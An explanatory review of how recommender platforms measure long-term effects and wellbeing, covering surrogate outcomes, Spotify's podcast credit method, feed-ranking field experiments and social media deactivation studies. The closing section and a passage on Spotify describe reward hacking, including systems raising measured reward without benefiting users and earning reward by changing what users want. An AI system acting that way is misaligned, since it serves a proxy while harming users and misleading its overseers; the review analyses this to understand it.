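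Many recommendations also contribute to the same effect. At 400 videos a day, the average user of the Chinese app with the sleep reminders gets about 24,000 recommendations in 60 days. Some recommendations matter only in combination. Introducing someone to a podcast may achieve little unless later recommendations bring it up again, and a different team may be in charge of those. The value function has to assign a number to each video, but a randomised trial can show that one ranking formula leaves people happier than another without showing which of the 24,000 videos were responsible.

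By the time a slow outcome can be measured, the system has changed. In *Progressive Horizon Learning*, Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues (2023) point out that a model trained on 60-day outcomes always learns from recommendations at least 60 days old, however often engineers retrain it, and customers' tastes may have shifted since. The platform also changes through experiments, and platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 of them a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The recommender may also react to the change being tested. Luo and colleagues believe this happened with the sleep reminders. If so, a result measured after eight weeks includes the system's response as well as the users'.

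Yi and colleagues at Amazon reduce the wait by training one model on several horizons at once, for example whether a customer is still active after 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. The model learns from each outcome only after its date has passed, so a recommendation made three weeks ago helps to train the predictions for 1, 7 and 14 days but not those for 30 and 60. The system ranks items by the longest horizon for which it has enough outcomes and accurate enough predictions, so it moves from short-term to long-term goals as data come in. It can be used from the first day, but its 60-day predictions are still trained on recommendations at least 60 days old.

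### Verdicts that changed with time

Stopping an experiment early can lead to the wrong decision. YouTube began lowering the ranking of sensational, tabloid-style videos in 2015. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube later mentioned only the gain, which it put at 0.5% over two and a half months.

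A result can change sign in this way if a change has two effects that work at different speeds. Removing a tempting video costs viewing immediately, while trust in the feed builds up slowly. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that the effect of a ranking change on daily users of social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that a change costs 1% of watch time at once and eventually wins back 1.4% at that speed. After t months, its effect is

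−1% + 1.4% × (1 − 2^(−t))

| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Slow gain so far | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −1.0% | +0.2% | −0.8% |
| 3 weeks | −1.0% | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 3 months | −1.0% | +1.2% | +0.2% |
| Eventually | −1.0% | +1.4% | +0.4% |

The net effect becomes positive after nearly two months. At 13 organisations whose practices Sigerson and colleagues cite, most experiments ran for two weeks or less, which is too short to see even a third of the slow gain.

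The Facebook users whose ranking formula lost some of its quality terms showed the opposite pattern. They were more active after a month but less active after two years. The published figures do not show when the effect reversed. In another Facebook experiment, users received only the notifications that seemed relevant to them. They spent less time on the service at first, but more than the control group after a year. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. At first they searched more to complete the same task, which would have looked like an improvement if Bing were judged by the number of searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

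Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not regard reversals as a widespread problem, and the participants agreed that published cases probably overstate the problem because reversals make better stories. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

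The Netflix comparison would miss a reversal that took a year, though. Participants also said that reversals are more common with changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. A platform trying to improve wellbeing would often change the quality of what people see, so the low overall rate of reversals should not reassure it much.

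Even when an effect doesn't reverse, its size can change a lot over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the longer run. At the music service Pandora, some effects of showing more or fewer advertisements were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### From clicks to watch time

In 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by time watched instead of clicks, and views immediately dropped by 20%. This change of goal is sometimes taken for another reversal. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares choosing by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while changing channels.

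However, Meyerson's *YouTube Now*, the company's explanation to video makers, says that watch time rose immediately. Clicks and watch time therefore moved in opposite directions from the start, and the decision could look good without either trend reversing. Cunningham and colleagues report a later rise in retention, which is the evidence of a delayed benefit.

After the switch, YouTube took a longer period into account, favouring videos that led to more viewing over the rest of the visit, including whatever people watched after the next video. Meyerson wrote that more viewing was a signal that people were happier with what they found, and that YouTube had a lot of room to grow because the average household watched several hours of television a day. But counting viewing over a longer period did not settle whether it was worthwhile. By 2021 the company acknowledged that not all watch time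 is equal, giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

### How Spotify credits a recommendation

For Spotify's podcast recommender, Maystre and colleagues wanted to score each podcast by how much recommending it today would add to a user's listening over the following months, with the rest of the app unchanged. Total listening was too noisy to show this effect, so they assumed that recommendations matter mainly because they start habits with particular shows, and measured those habits one show at a time.

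For each user and show, the system keeps a record of how regularly the user listens:

new record = α × old record + (1 − α) × (1 if they listened today, 0 if not)

With α = 0.9, a first listen moves the record from 0 to 0.1. If the user returns the next day, it rises to 0.19; otherwise, it falls to 0.09. Using several values of α lets the system distinguish a recent interest from an old habit. A second model uses this record and the user's tastes to predict V, the number of future days on which the user will listen to the show. Maystre and colleagues call this prediction "stickiness".

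The value of a recommendation is then a product of two differences:

[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

The first bracket is how much the recommendation raises the chance of a listen today, so a recommendation gets little credit for a show the user would have played anyway. The second is how many days of listening one listen leads to, including today.

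For shows that a user has never tried, the formula becomes simpler. Spotify chose new shows for some users but withheld the recommendations, and these users were about ten times less likely to discover the shows. Maystre and colleagues could therefore treat both subtracted terms as zero:

score = P(listen) × (1 + expected days of return)

They estimated each show's days of return by counting how often people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier came back in the 59 days after discovery. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the new score can change a ranking.

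| Podcast | P(listen) | Expected days of return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interview | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Daily science programme | 0.06 | 9 | 0.60 |

The old system, which ranked by the chance of a listen, would have put the interview first.

### The assumptions behind the credit

Spotify can assign credit to single recommendations only because the method assumes a good deal about how they work.

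1. The existing system sometimes recommends each show to each kind of user, so its records contain the necessary comparisons.
2. Recommending one show does not affect listening to another. All the credit for listening to a show can then go to recommendations of that show.
3. Once the system has updated its record of a user's listening to a show, it no longer matters how the listening came about. People who found a show by searching can then teach the system about people who found it through a recommendation.
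4. The user's tastes, present situation and listening record contain everything needed for the predictions.
5. Each day with any listening counts equally, whether it lasted a minute or three hours.

Maystre and colleagues accept that the second assumption is probably false. A successful recommendation can displace other listening, and an annoying one can make someone close the app. The third assumption held up well. Although the system had learned from discoveries across Spotify, its predictions closely matched how people behaved after a home-screen recommendation.

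These assumptions greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The margin of error for total podcast listening was over 350 times as large as for the Spotify method. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the method's precision would take more than 120,000 (350²) times as much data.

### What the podcast experiments found

In the first experiment, each user in 12 countries or regions got one recommendation at the top of the home screen, chosen from a list of 3 to 74 shows. For 37% of users, all the methods chose the same show. Among the rest, people whose recommendation came from the long-term method spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days than those in the control group. They listened to it on 32% more days, although fewer of them tried it. The median also rose by more than 80%, so the increase was not due to just a few devoted fans.

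The 81% refers to one recommended show, which is a small part of what anyone hears. A second experiment changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks and measured all podcast listening in the app. In the eighth week, people whose recommendations came from the long-term method spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts. The gain took many weeks to develop fully, so an early measurement would have understated it. Because total podcast listening rose, the new listening did not merely replace other podcasts, but it may have replaced music, conversation or sleep.

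The target throughout was listening. Maystre and colleagues describe the habits as satisfying, but the system receives the same reward for a programme someone looks forward to every morning as for one they struggle to switch off. In the model of a viewer with two selves, both programmes would look sticky. A longer horizon can filter out shows that people try once and drop, but compulsive habits also last 60 days. A system with a longer horizon can also earn more reward by changing what its users want.

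The method would be hard to adapt to wellbeing, because a life satisfaction score cannot be divided among shows the way Spotify divides listening time, where every minute belongs to one show. The method also assumes that one recommendation does not affect anything else, which would exclude much of what matters. If a gripping podcast keeps someone awake, the harm appears in the next day's work and mood, but the record of that podcast contains only another day of listening.

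### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

Most companies avoid the wait by using a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure after some weeks instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. Call the change under test T, the surrogate S and the outcome Y. For the surrogate to replace the outcome, Y must be independent of T once S is known:

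P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

In other words, among people with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug must be exactly as likely to have a heart attack as those who did not. This holds only if everything the drug does to the heart shows up in blood pressure. Spotify's third assumption is a condition of this kind, with the listening record as the surrogate. The relation between S and Y must also be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to estimate it.

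The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as using visits in the first week to predict visits after six months. Participants told Sigerson and colleagues that it is often hard to find a better one. It works less well when the outcome is rare, such as booking a holiday, or when a company can raise revenue now in ways that drive customers away later.

Wang and colleagues tested which habits predicted that an occasional visitor would become a frequent one five months later, and chose two: watching a wide range of topics and returning soon to the home page. The predictions were modestly accurate. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, a model using all the habits they studied would correctly identify the frequent visitor about 69% of the time. Among people who had been about equally active at the start, this fell to between 57% and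 63%.

They then built each habit into the reward of a live recommender. For variety, they used entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a user's recent viewing that goes to topic i. The system multiplies the ordinary reward for a video by

e^(5 × change in H)

Suppose someone has watched nine football videos and one about cooking, so that H is about 0.33. A second cooking video would raise H to 0.47 and roughly double the reward, while a tenth football video would lower H slightly and cut the reward by about 10%. In live tests, a measure of long-term visiting and the range of topics people watched both improved. Rewarding quick returns to the home page also led to more frequent visits. The paper's title refers to "long-term user experience", but Wang and colleagues say they study only one aspect of it, users coming back.

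The live tests were necessary because habits can predict an outcome without causing it. People with a lot of free time may watch a wide range of topics and visit often, but showing a busy person a wider range of topics would not necessarily make them visit more. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, researchers compared the real long-term effects with estimates from records of ordinary behaviour. Several standard methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations at the workshop nevertheless reported that surrogates estimated from such records usually led to the same release decisions as the long-term outcome.

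*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender for new items that uses early outcomes as imperfect predictors of a delayed reward. This lets it start learning immediately, without waiting for that reward.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can fail even when it really does improve the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ranking formula lifts return visits by 0.1 SD. Each additional SD of visits brings 0.2 SD more wellbeing, because people keep in touch with their friends. The formula also makes the feed more gripping late at night, and the lost sleep costs 0.05 SD of wellbeing. The total effect is

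0.1 × 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.03 SD

A company that tracks only visits will expect a gain of 0.02 SD, even though it has made its users slightly worse off. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines this surrogate paradox as a case in which, on average, the change raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, but the change lowers the outcome. Testing the formula on more people would make the estimate of 0.02 more precise without correcting its error.

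The independence condition fails here because visits do not capture the loss of sleep. Of two otherwise similar people who visit equally often, the one with the new formula scores 0.05 SD lower. If the company also recorded sleep, it could combine the two measurements into one prediction, known as a surrogate index, and get the right answer, though the index would still miss any effect that nobody thought to record.

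Researchers have worked out when the paradox cannot occur. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that are together sufficient.

- People with higher values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The change shifts the surrogate upwards, or at least nowhere downwards.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who received the change do at least as well as those who did not.

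The example meets the first two conditions and violates the third. A short experiment can check the second, and past records can help with the first. To check the third, a company has to measure the outcome itself among people who received the change, which requires the wait that the surrogate was meant to avoid. The check can still be useful if later changes work in a similar way.

An average can also hide the problem. Suppose that the formula raises everyone's wellbeing by 0.02 SD through more visits, but one user in ten loses sleep, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.1 SD. Average wellbeing then rises by 0.01 SD, while a tenth of users are 0.08 SD worse off. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work from 2021 that sets limits on how many people could be worse off in this way despite a favourable surrogate.

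### The search for a surrogate for wellbeing

No short-term signal appears to have passed a public test as a surrogate for wellbeing. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues found little public information about using user surveys to steer recommendations towards wellbeing. The evidence that Sigerson and colleagues gathered in 2026 concerns business outcomes such as daily users and revenue.

Some experiments have measured both an early signal and wellbeing. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the service by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with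 others, again with no detectable effect on general wellbeing. Satisfaction and social comparison may still be useful signals, since a 2% fall in unfavourable comparisons could improve wellbeing by too little to detect.

The experiment on phone use by Allcott and colleagues shows what a successful test might look like. For each minute of daily use that they cut, the payments raised the index of wellbeing by 0.0016 SD and the self-set limits raised it by 0.0018 SD. If many different changes produced the same ratio, a fall in minutes of use could serve as a surrogate for a rise in wellbeing. But the experiment tested only two changes, and chance could explain the gain from the limits. Both changes also reduced use by helping people to stop. A feed that reduced use by becoming dull, or raised it by reconnecting old friends, might have a quite different ratio.

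Early measurements of usage predict later usage well, so the obvious way to predict long-term wellbeing is to measure wellbeing early. But the WHO-5 questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so half the period people describe after a one-week test falls before the test began. One platform suggested asking people about their last session on the app, as a step between surveys about single posts and surveys about life in general. A platform would still have to establish whether a good session predicts higher wellbeing months later.

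To do that, it would need many long experiments, each measuring the early signal and later wellbeing, and then further experiments to check whether the relation held. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have such a collection even for business outcomes. Small effects make the task harder. Suppose the true effects of different ranking changes on wellbeing typically differ by 0.02 SD. With 6,300 people per group answering the survey, the error in each experiment would be about 0.018 SD, nearly as large as those differences, and chance would account for over 40% of the variation between experiments. With 100,000 people per group, it would account for about 5%.

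## Field experiments that measured wellbeing and empathy

Researchers can test a ranking change without a platform's cooperation by altering the feed in the user's browser. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested ranking changes this way on three platforms at once, during and after the 2024 US presidential election campaign, and surveyed participants about their wellbeing and empathy.

### Five alternative feeds

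Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension sent the text of roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server. There, a program called a ranker could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

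The team picked three rankers through a competition among researchers and added two of their own.

| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed curiosity, compassion, respect or careful reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat |
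| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources, up to 15% of the feed |

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey. About 17,100 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first full survey. The paper's group sizes total 9,709 (2,729 in the control group and 6,980 with a ranker) because they include about 320 people who kept the extension but skipped that survey.

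The rankers ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but the last survey took place in mid-January, roughly three to four months after the rankers started. An earlier survey took place in the week before the election, when three of the rankers had been changing Facebook feeds for only about one to two weeks.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) listed the ten primary outcomes of *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* in a public registry before the rankers started. Listing outcomes in advance makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Two were wellbeing, measured with the WHO-5, and empathy with political opponents, measured with the two-question index. Three concerned political conflict: affective polarisation (how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other's), support for political violence, and beliefs about opponents' support for it. The others were political knowledge,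 meaningful connections on the platforms, other experiences there, negative emotions while reading the feed, and use of social media. The team later combined connections and experiences into one index.

### What changed and what did not

The paper's supplement gives each estimate's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. These are the results for all five rankers together.

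| Survey outcome | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Empathy with opponents | 0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Support for political violence | 0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that opponents support violence | 0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |

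Polarisation fell slightly. When people rated the two parties' supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the average gap of about 40 degrees narrowed by 1.5. The researchers note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the rankers reversed about two and a half years of growth. But the interval for this change runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so this part of the index, taken alone, could be due to chance. About half the improvement in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which would not make them more empathetic towards the other.

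With this many outcomes, one may cross the usual significance threshold by luck. An early plan for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included a correction for this, but the published significance levels are uncorrected. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of outcomes tested. For the seven in the table, the p-value for experiences rises from about 0.002 to 0.01, which is still convincing, while the one for polarisation rises from about 0.02 to 0.17. The polarisation estimates for all five rankers pointed the same way, which supports a real effect. But all five were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would shift every estimate in the same direction.

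The finding that experiences worsened is therefore the firmer of the two. The index covers whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Add News also had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation (−0.044 SD), so a company would have chosen or rejected the same feed depending on which survey it used. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team's lack of user testing may explain the decline, or that more news about the other side may be a "downer".

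Add News did not detectably improve news knowledge either. The quiz had five headlines per survey instead of the ten planned, so each person's score was noisier, and the interval for knowledge is the widest in the table.

The paper reports that time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.20. These changes are small in absolute terms, but the increase on X is about a tenth of the roughly 3 minutes a day that people averaged there in the browser.

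The figures for time, unlike those from the surveys, seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They match the estimates for the two bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, probably because the statistical model compared people on the same date and at the same stage of the experiment. The researchers had assigned the control group the bridging rankers' start date, which left no matching control users for the other three rankers. Separate estimates for each ranker show that Diverse Approval reduced time on X by 0.51 minutes a day, while the simple average of all five is a rise of 0.13 minutes. Some of these feeds may well have increased the use of X, but the headline figure overstates how general the increase was.

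### How many people an experiment needs

A null result means that chance could explain the measured difference, not that the effect is zero. The interval for wellbeing excludes an average improvement of 0.05 SD but includes one of 0.027 SD, the size of the change in polarisation. The experiment therefore does not show that polarisation is easier to change than wellbeing.

The required sample size follows from how precisely an experiment measures a difference. Suppose that two groups of n people each answer a survey once. In SD units, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). A result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of such a result, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors away:

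d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7/d²

For d = 0.03, this is about 17,400 people per group.

Surveying the same people before and after reduces this number, because researchers can compare each person with their earlier self, and lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people drop out. If r is the correlation between a person's answers in two surveys, a comparison of changes needs

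n ≈ 2(1 − r) × 15.7/d²

With r = 0.8, the number per group falls to about 7,000. With r = 0.5 it does not fall, because each person's change contains the noise from two surveys. A third survey can reduce the noise further.

But attrition, the loss of participants over time, increases the number of people a study must recruit. Only 53% of the sample answered either later survey. People who answered only the first survey provide no information about change, so the estimates depend on about 5,000 people. At that rate, a study that needs 7,000 complete sets of answers per group has to recruit about 13,200 people per group. The team had hoped for up to 12,000 people in the final survey and got 3,739. Beknazar-Yuzbashev left blank the registry field for the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

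The published standard errors account for the repeated surveys and the attrition, so the experiment's chance of detecting an effect of a given size can be calculated from them. If the true effect on each outcome were 0.03 SD, the experiment would have had about a 71% chance of detecting it for polarisation, 35% for wellbeing, 19% for empathy and 10% for news knowledge. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have had to be about 0.053 SD for wellbeing and about 0.078 SD for empathy.

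Attrition can also bias a result if different kinds of people leave each group. If an unpleasant feed drove away its unhappiest users, the average wellbeing of those who remained would be too high. In this experiment, the share of people who answered a later survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the control group and the rest. The researchers also found no sign that a ranker changed which kinds of people responded, though they could check only the characteristics they had recorded.

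### A stronger change on one platform

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had already used a browser extension to change feeds on X. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. The researchers focused on posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. A language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

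The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure to them by 23%. Both experiments began with three days of unchanged feeds, followed by a week of altered ones.

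People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer the day after the experiment (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Chance is a less likely explanation because the effects went in opposite directions, although each was only just statistically significant. These figures can't be converted to standard deviations using the later experiment's SD of 35 degrees, because that SD is for the gap between ratings of the two parties. If we assume that ratings of the other party alone had an SD of 20 to 25 degrees, 2.11 degrees would be about 0.08 to 0.11 SD.

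Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions in two ways and got different results. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (5 points lower on a 100-point scale) and less sadness (almost 4 points lower). A later survey about how often people had felt such emotions on social media over the past week found no significant difference. The feed may have changed people's mood for only a few minutes, or people may not remember their moods well enough to report a change.

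The two projects changed feeds to very different degrees. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained political posts and told them to use X daily, only in the browser. Participants averaged 44 minutes a day there, compared with under 9 minutes a day in the browser across all three platforms in the six-month experiment. Meta's trials around the 2020 election, which included chronological feeds and fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarisation. Those trials changed where posts came from or how they were ordered, without singling out hostile ones, which may explain the difference in results.

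Neither Piccardi and colleagues' warmth scale nor their emotion questions measured empathy. Someone can feel warmer towards opponents without understanding them any better.

### Paying people to leave

Leaving a platform is a much larger change than reordering its posts. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. They also spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone.

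For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

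| Platform and year | Time away | People in the analysis | Improvement in wellbeing or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | About 1,600 | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 17,802 | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 13,480 | 0.041 SD |

The Facebook result from 2020 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. The Facebook improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. It is about 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which was 0.27 SD in one review of 419 trials. The Instagram improvement is about 15% of that average.

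Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, weighted by precision. Their results ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from studies with about 150 people or fewer. By the formula above, the effect must be at least about 0.47 SD for a simple comparison of two groups of 70 to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a study of that size can produce a large estimate by chance.

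Phone records from some of the 2020 participants showed that people paid to leave Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes a day on all apps combined. People paid to leave Instagram moved all the saved time to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other phone apps. If TikTok and YouTube affect mood in similar ways, the result understates the effect of social media as a whole.

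Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and all of them were willing to leave a platform for $25 a week. People who depend on a platform for their friendships may have declined to take part, and they might have felt worse without it.

### Why wellbeing hardly changed

One explanation is that feeds have little influence on how people feel about their lives. The small effects of deactivation support this. If giving up Facebook for weeks improves mood by only 0.060 SD, reordering the feed seems unlikely to do much more. It still could, since a feed that put people back in touch with old friends might be better for them than no feed.

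The main weakness of this explanation is that all these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay may miss invitations, whereas a whole group that left together might start meeting in person. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges in 2004 and 2005, which affected whole campuses at once. The study found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, a change about 40% larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. But Facebook had no news feed when it arrived, so the result is better evidence about social networks than about ranking.

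Alternatively, the questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real improvement. Random error in the answers cannot account for much of the shortfall. The three mood questions in the 2020 study had a reliability of 0.79, meaning that about 79% of the variation in scores reflected something the questions had in common. Random error shrinks an effect measured in SD to about 0.89 of its true size (the square root of 0.79), so an observed effect of 0.060 SD would correspond to a true effect of about 0.067 SD.

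A survey may be more likely to miss an effect when its question is too broad or covers the wrong period. At the industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, participants agreed that ranking changes seldom shift satisfaction, wellbeing or polarisation enough for typical experiments to detect, but often change how many people report specific experiences. One platform, which summed this up as "a narrow scope works", could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to raise their general wellbeing. An Instagram experiment in 2020 found that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe but not less common, a difference that a question about life in general would miss.

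The six-month experiment fits this pattern, since the rankers changed what people reported about their experiences on the platforms but not their answers about life as a whole. The problem is more serious for empathy, because none of these experiments shows that the empathy index can detect a change in people's circumstances. The deactivation studies show that a few questions about mood can do so if the sample is large enough. The null result for empathy could therefore reflect an insensitive measure, a small sample or no effect.

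Some groups may also change more than average. In the 2020 study, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, but no other group showed a clear effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

For the six-month experiment, the explanation with the most direct support is that the changes were too weak. The extension altered only the first part of each feed, and only on computers. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, and for them 9 minutes in the browser would be at most a tenth of that time. If a ranker covering everything a person saw would improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, and the effect were proportional to the share covered, then covering a tenth would improve it by 0.006 SD. Detecting that in a simple comparison would take about 436,000 people per group.

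The same weak changes still made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse, so a ranker that also covered phones might increase the harm as well as any benefit. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation further, because less polarised people share less hostile material and because journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. Nobody has tested that prediction, and it may not hold for wellbeing or empathy.

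The evidence suggests that changing one person's feed while their friends keep their usual feeds affects that person's wellbeing by at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation on average. The effect on empathy remains very uncertain. To find out what happens when everyone's feed changes, a platform would have to randomise whole communities, such as schools or towns, and survey people in each of them over several months.

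## Proxy failure and reward hacking in recommender systems

The field experiments changed people's feeds and then surveyed them about their wellbeing. A platform that wrote wellbeing into its value function would go further and choose every item by its score on some indicator of wellbeing. An indicator that works well in a survey may stop tracking wellbeing once the platform uses it to select items. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

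Proxy failure occurs when a proxy improves while the outcome it stands for stagnates or gets worse. In reward hacking, a learning system raises its measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A score can diverge from its goal in four ways: the platform may select items whose scores are too high by chance, the score may omit something that matters, someone may change the answers without changing the state they report, or the system may change the person who gives the answers.

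### Selecting on noise

Suppose that each video has a true value V to the viewer, and that the platform's score for it is V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, both follow bell curves, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average value of videos with a score of s is then

s × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E) = s/2

Videos that score 4 therefore have an average value of only 2. The errors average zero across all videos, but the videos with the highest scores tend to have positive errors. The more videos a platform can choose from, the more the top video's score overstates its value. Among ten videos, the top scorer has an average score of 2.2 and an average value of 1.1. Among a million, its average score is 6.9 and its average value is 3.4, while a platform that knew the true values would find a video with an average value of 4.9.

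This is a mild problem, since choosing by score still finds much better videos than choosing at random. Halving every score would not change their order, but correcting for noise can change it when some scores are noisier than others. A new video that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2. An older video scores 3, but its error variance is 0.25 because more people have rated it. Its expected value is 3/1.25 = 2.4, so it should rank first.

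The problem becomes severe when a few errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They assume that value and error are independent, that value has a finite mean, and that extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors. Under these assumptions (and a slightly stricter definition of a heavy tail), they prove that as the threshold t rises,

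average value of items scoring at least t → average value of all items

As selection on the score becomes stricter, the average value of the selected items can fall back towards the average for all items. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected items instead rises without bound.

The reason is that an extreme total usually comes from one extreme part. When huge errors are more common than hugely valuable videos, a huge score nearly always belongs to an ordinary video with a huge error. The following figures compare bell-curve errors with heavy-tailed errors (from a rescaled t distribution with three degrees of freedom) of the same variance.

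| Score | Average value, bell-curve errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a video that scores 20 is worth less than one that scores 4. Such high scores would also occur on a large platform. Among a million videos, more than 200 would score above 10, whereas with bell-curve errors almost certainly none would.

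Engineers often penalise a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, but this does not reliably prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a system can occasionally pick an item whose reward is enormously overestimated. This can raise its average reward arbitrarily high while hardly changing its behaviour and without benefiting its users.

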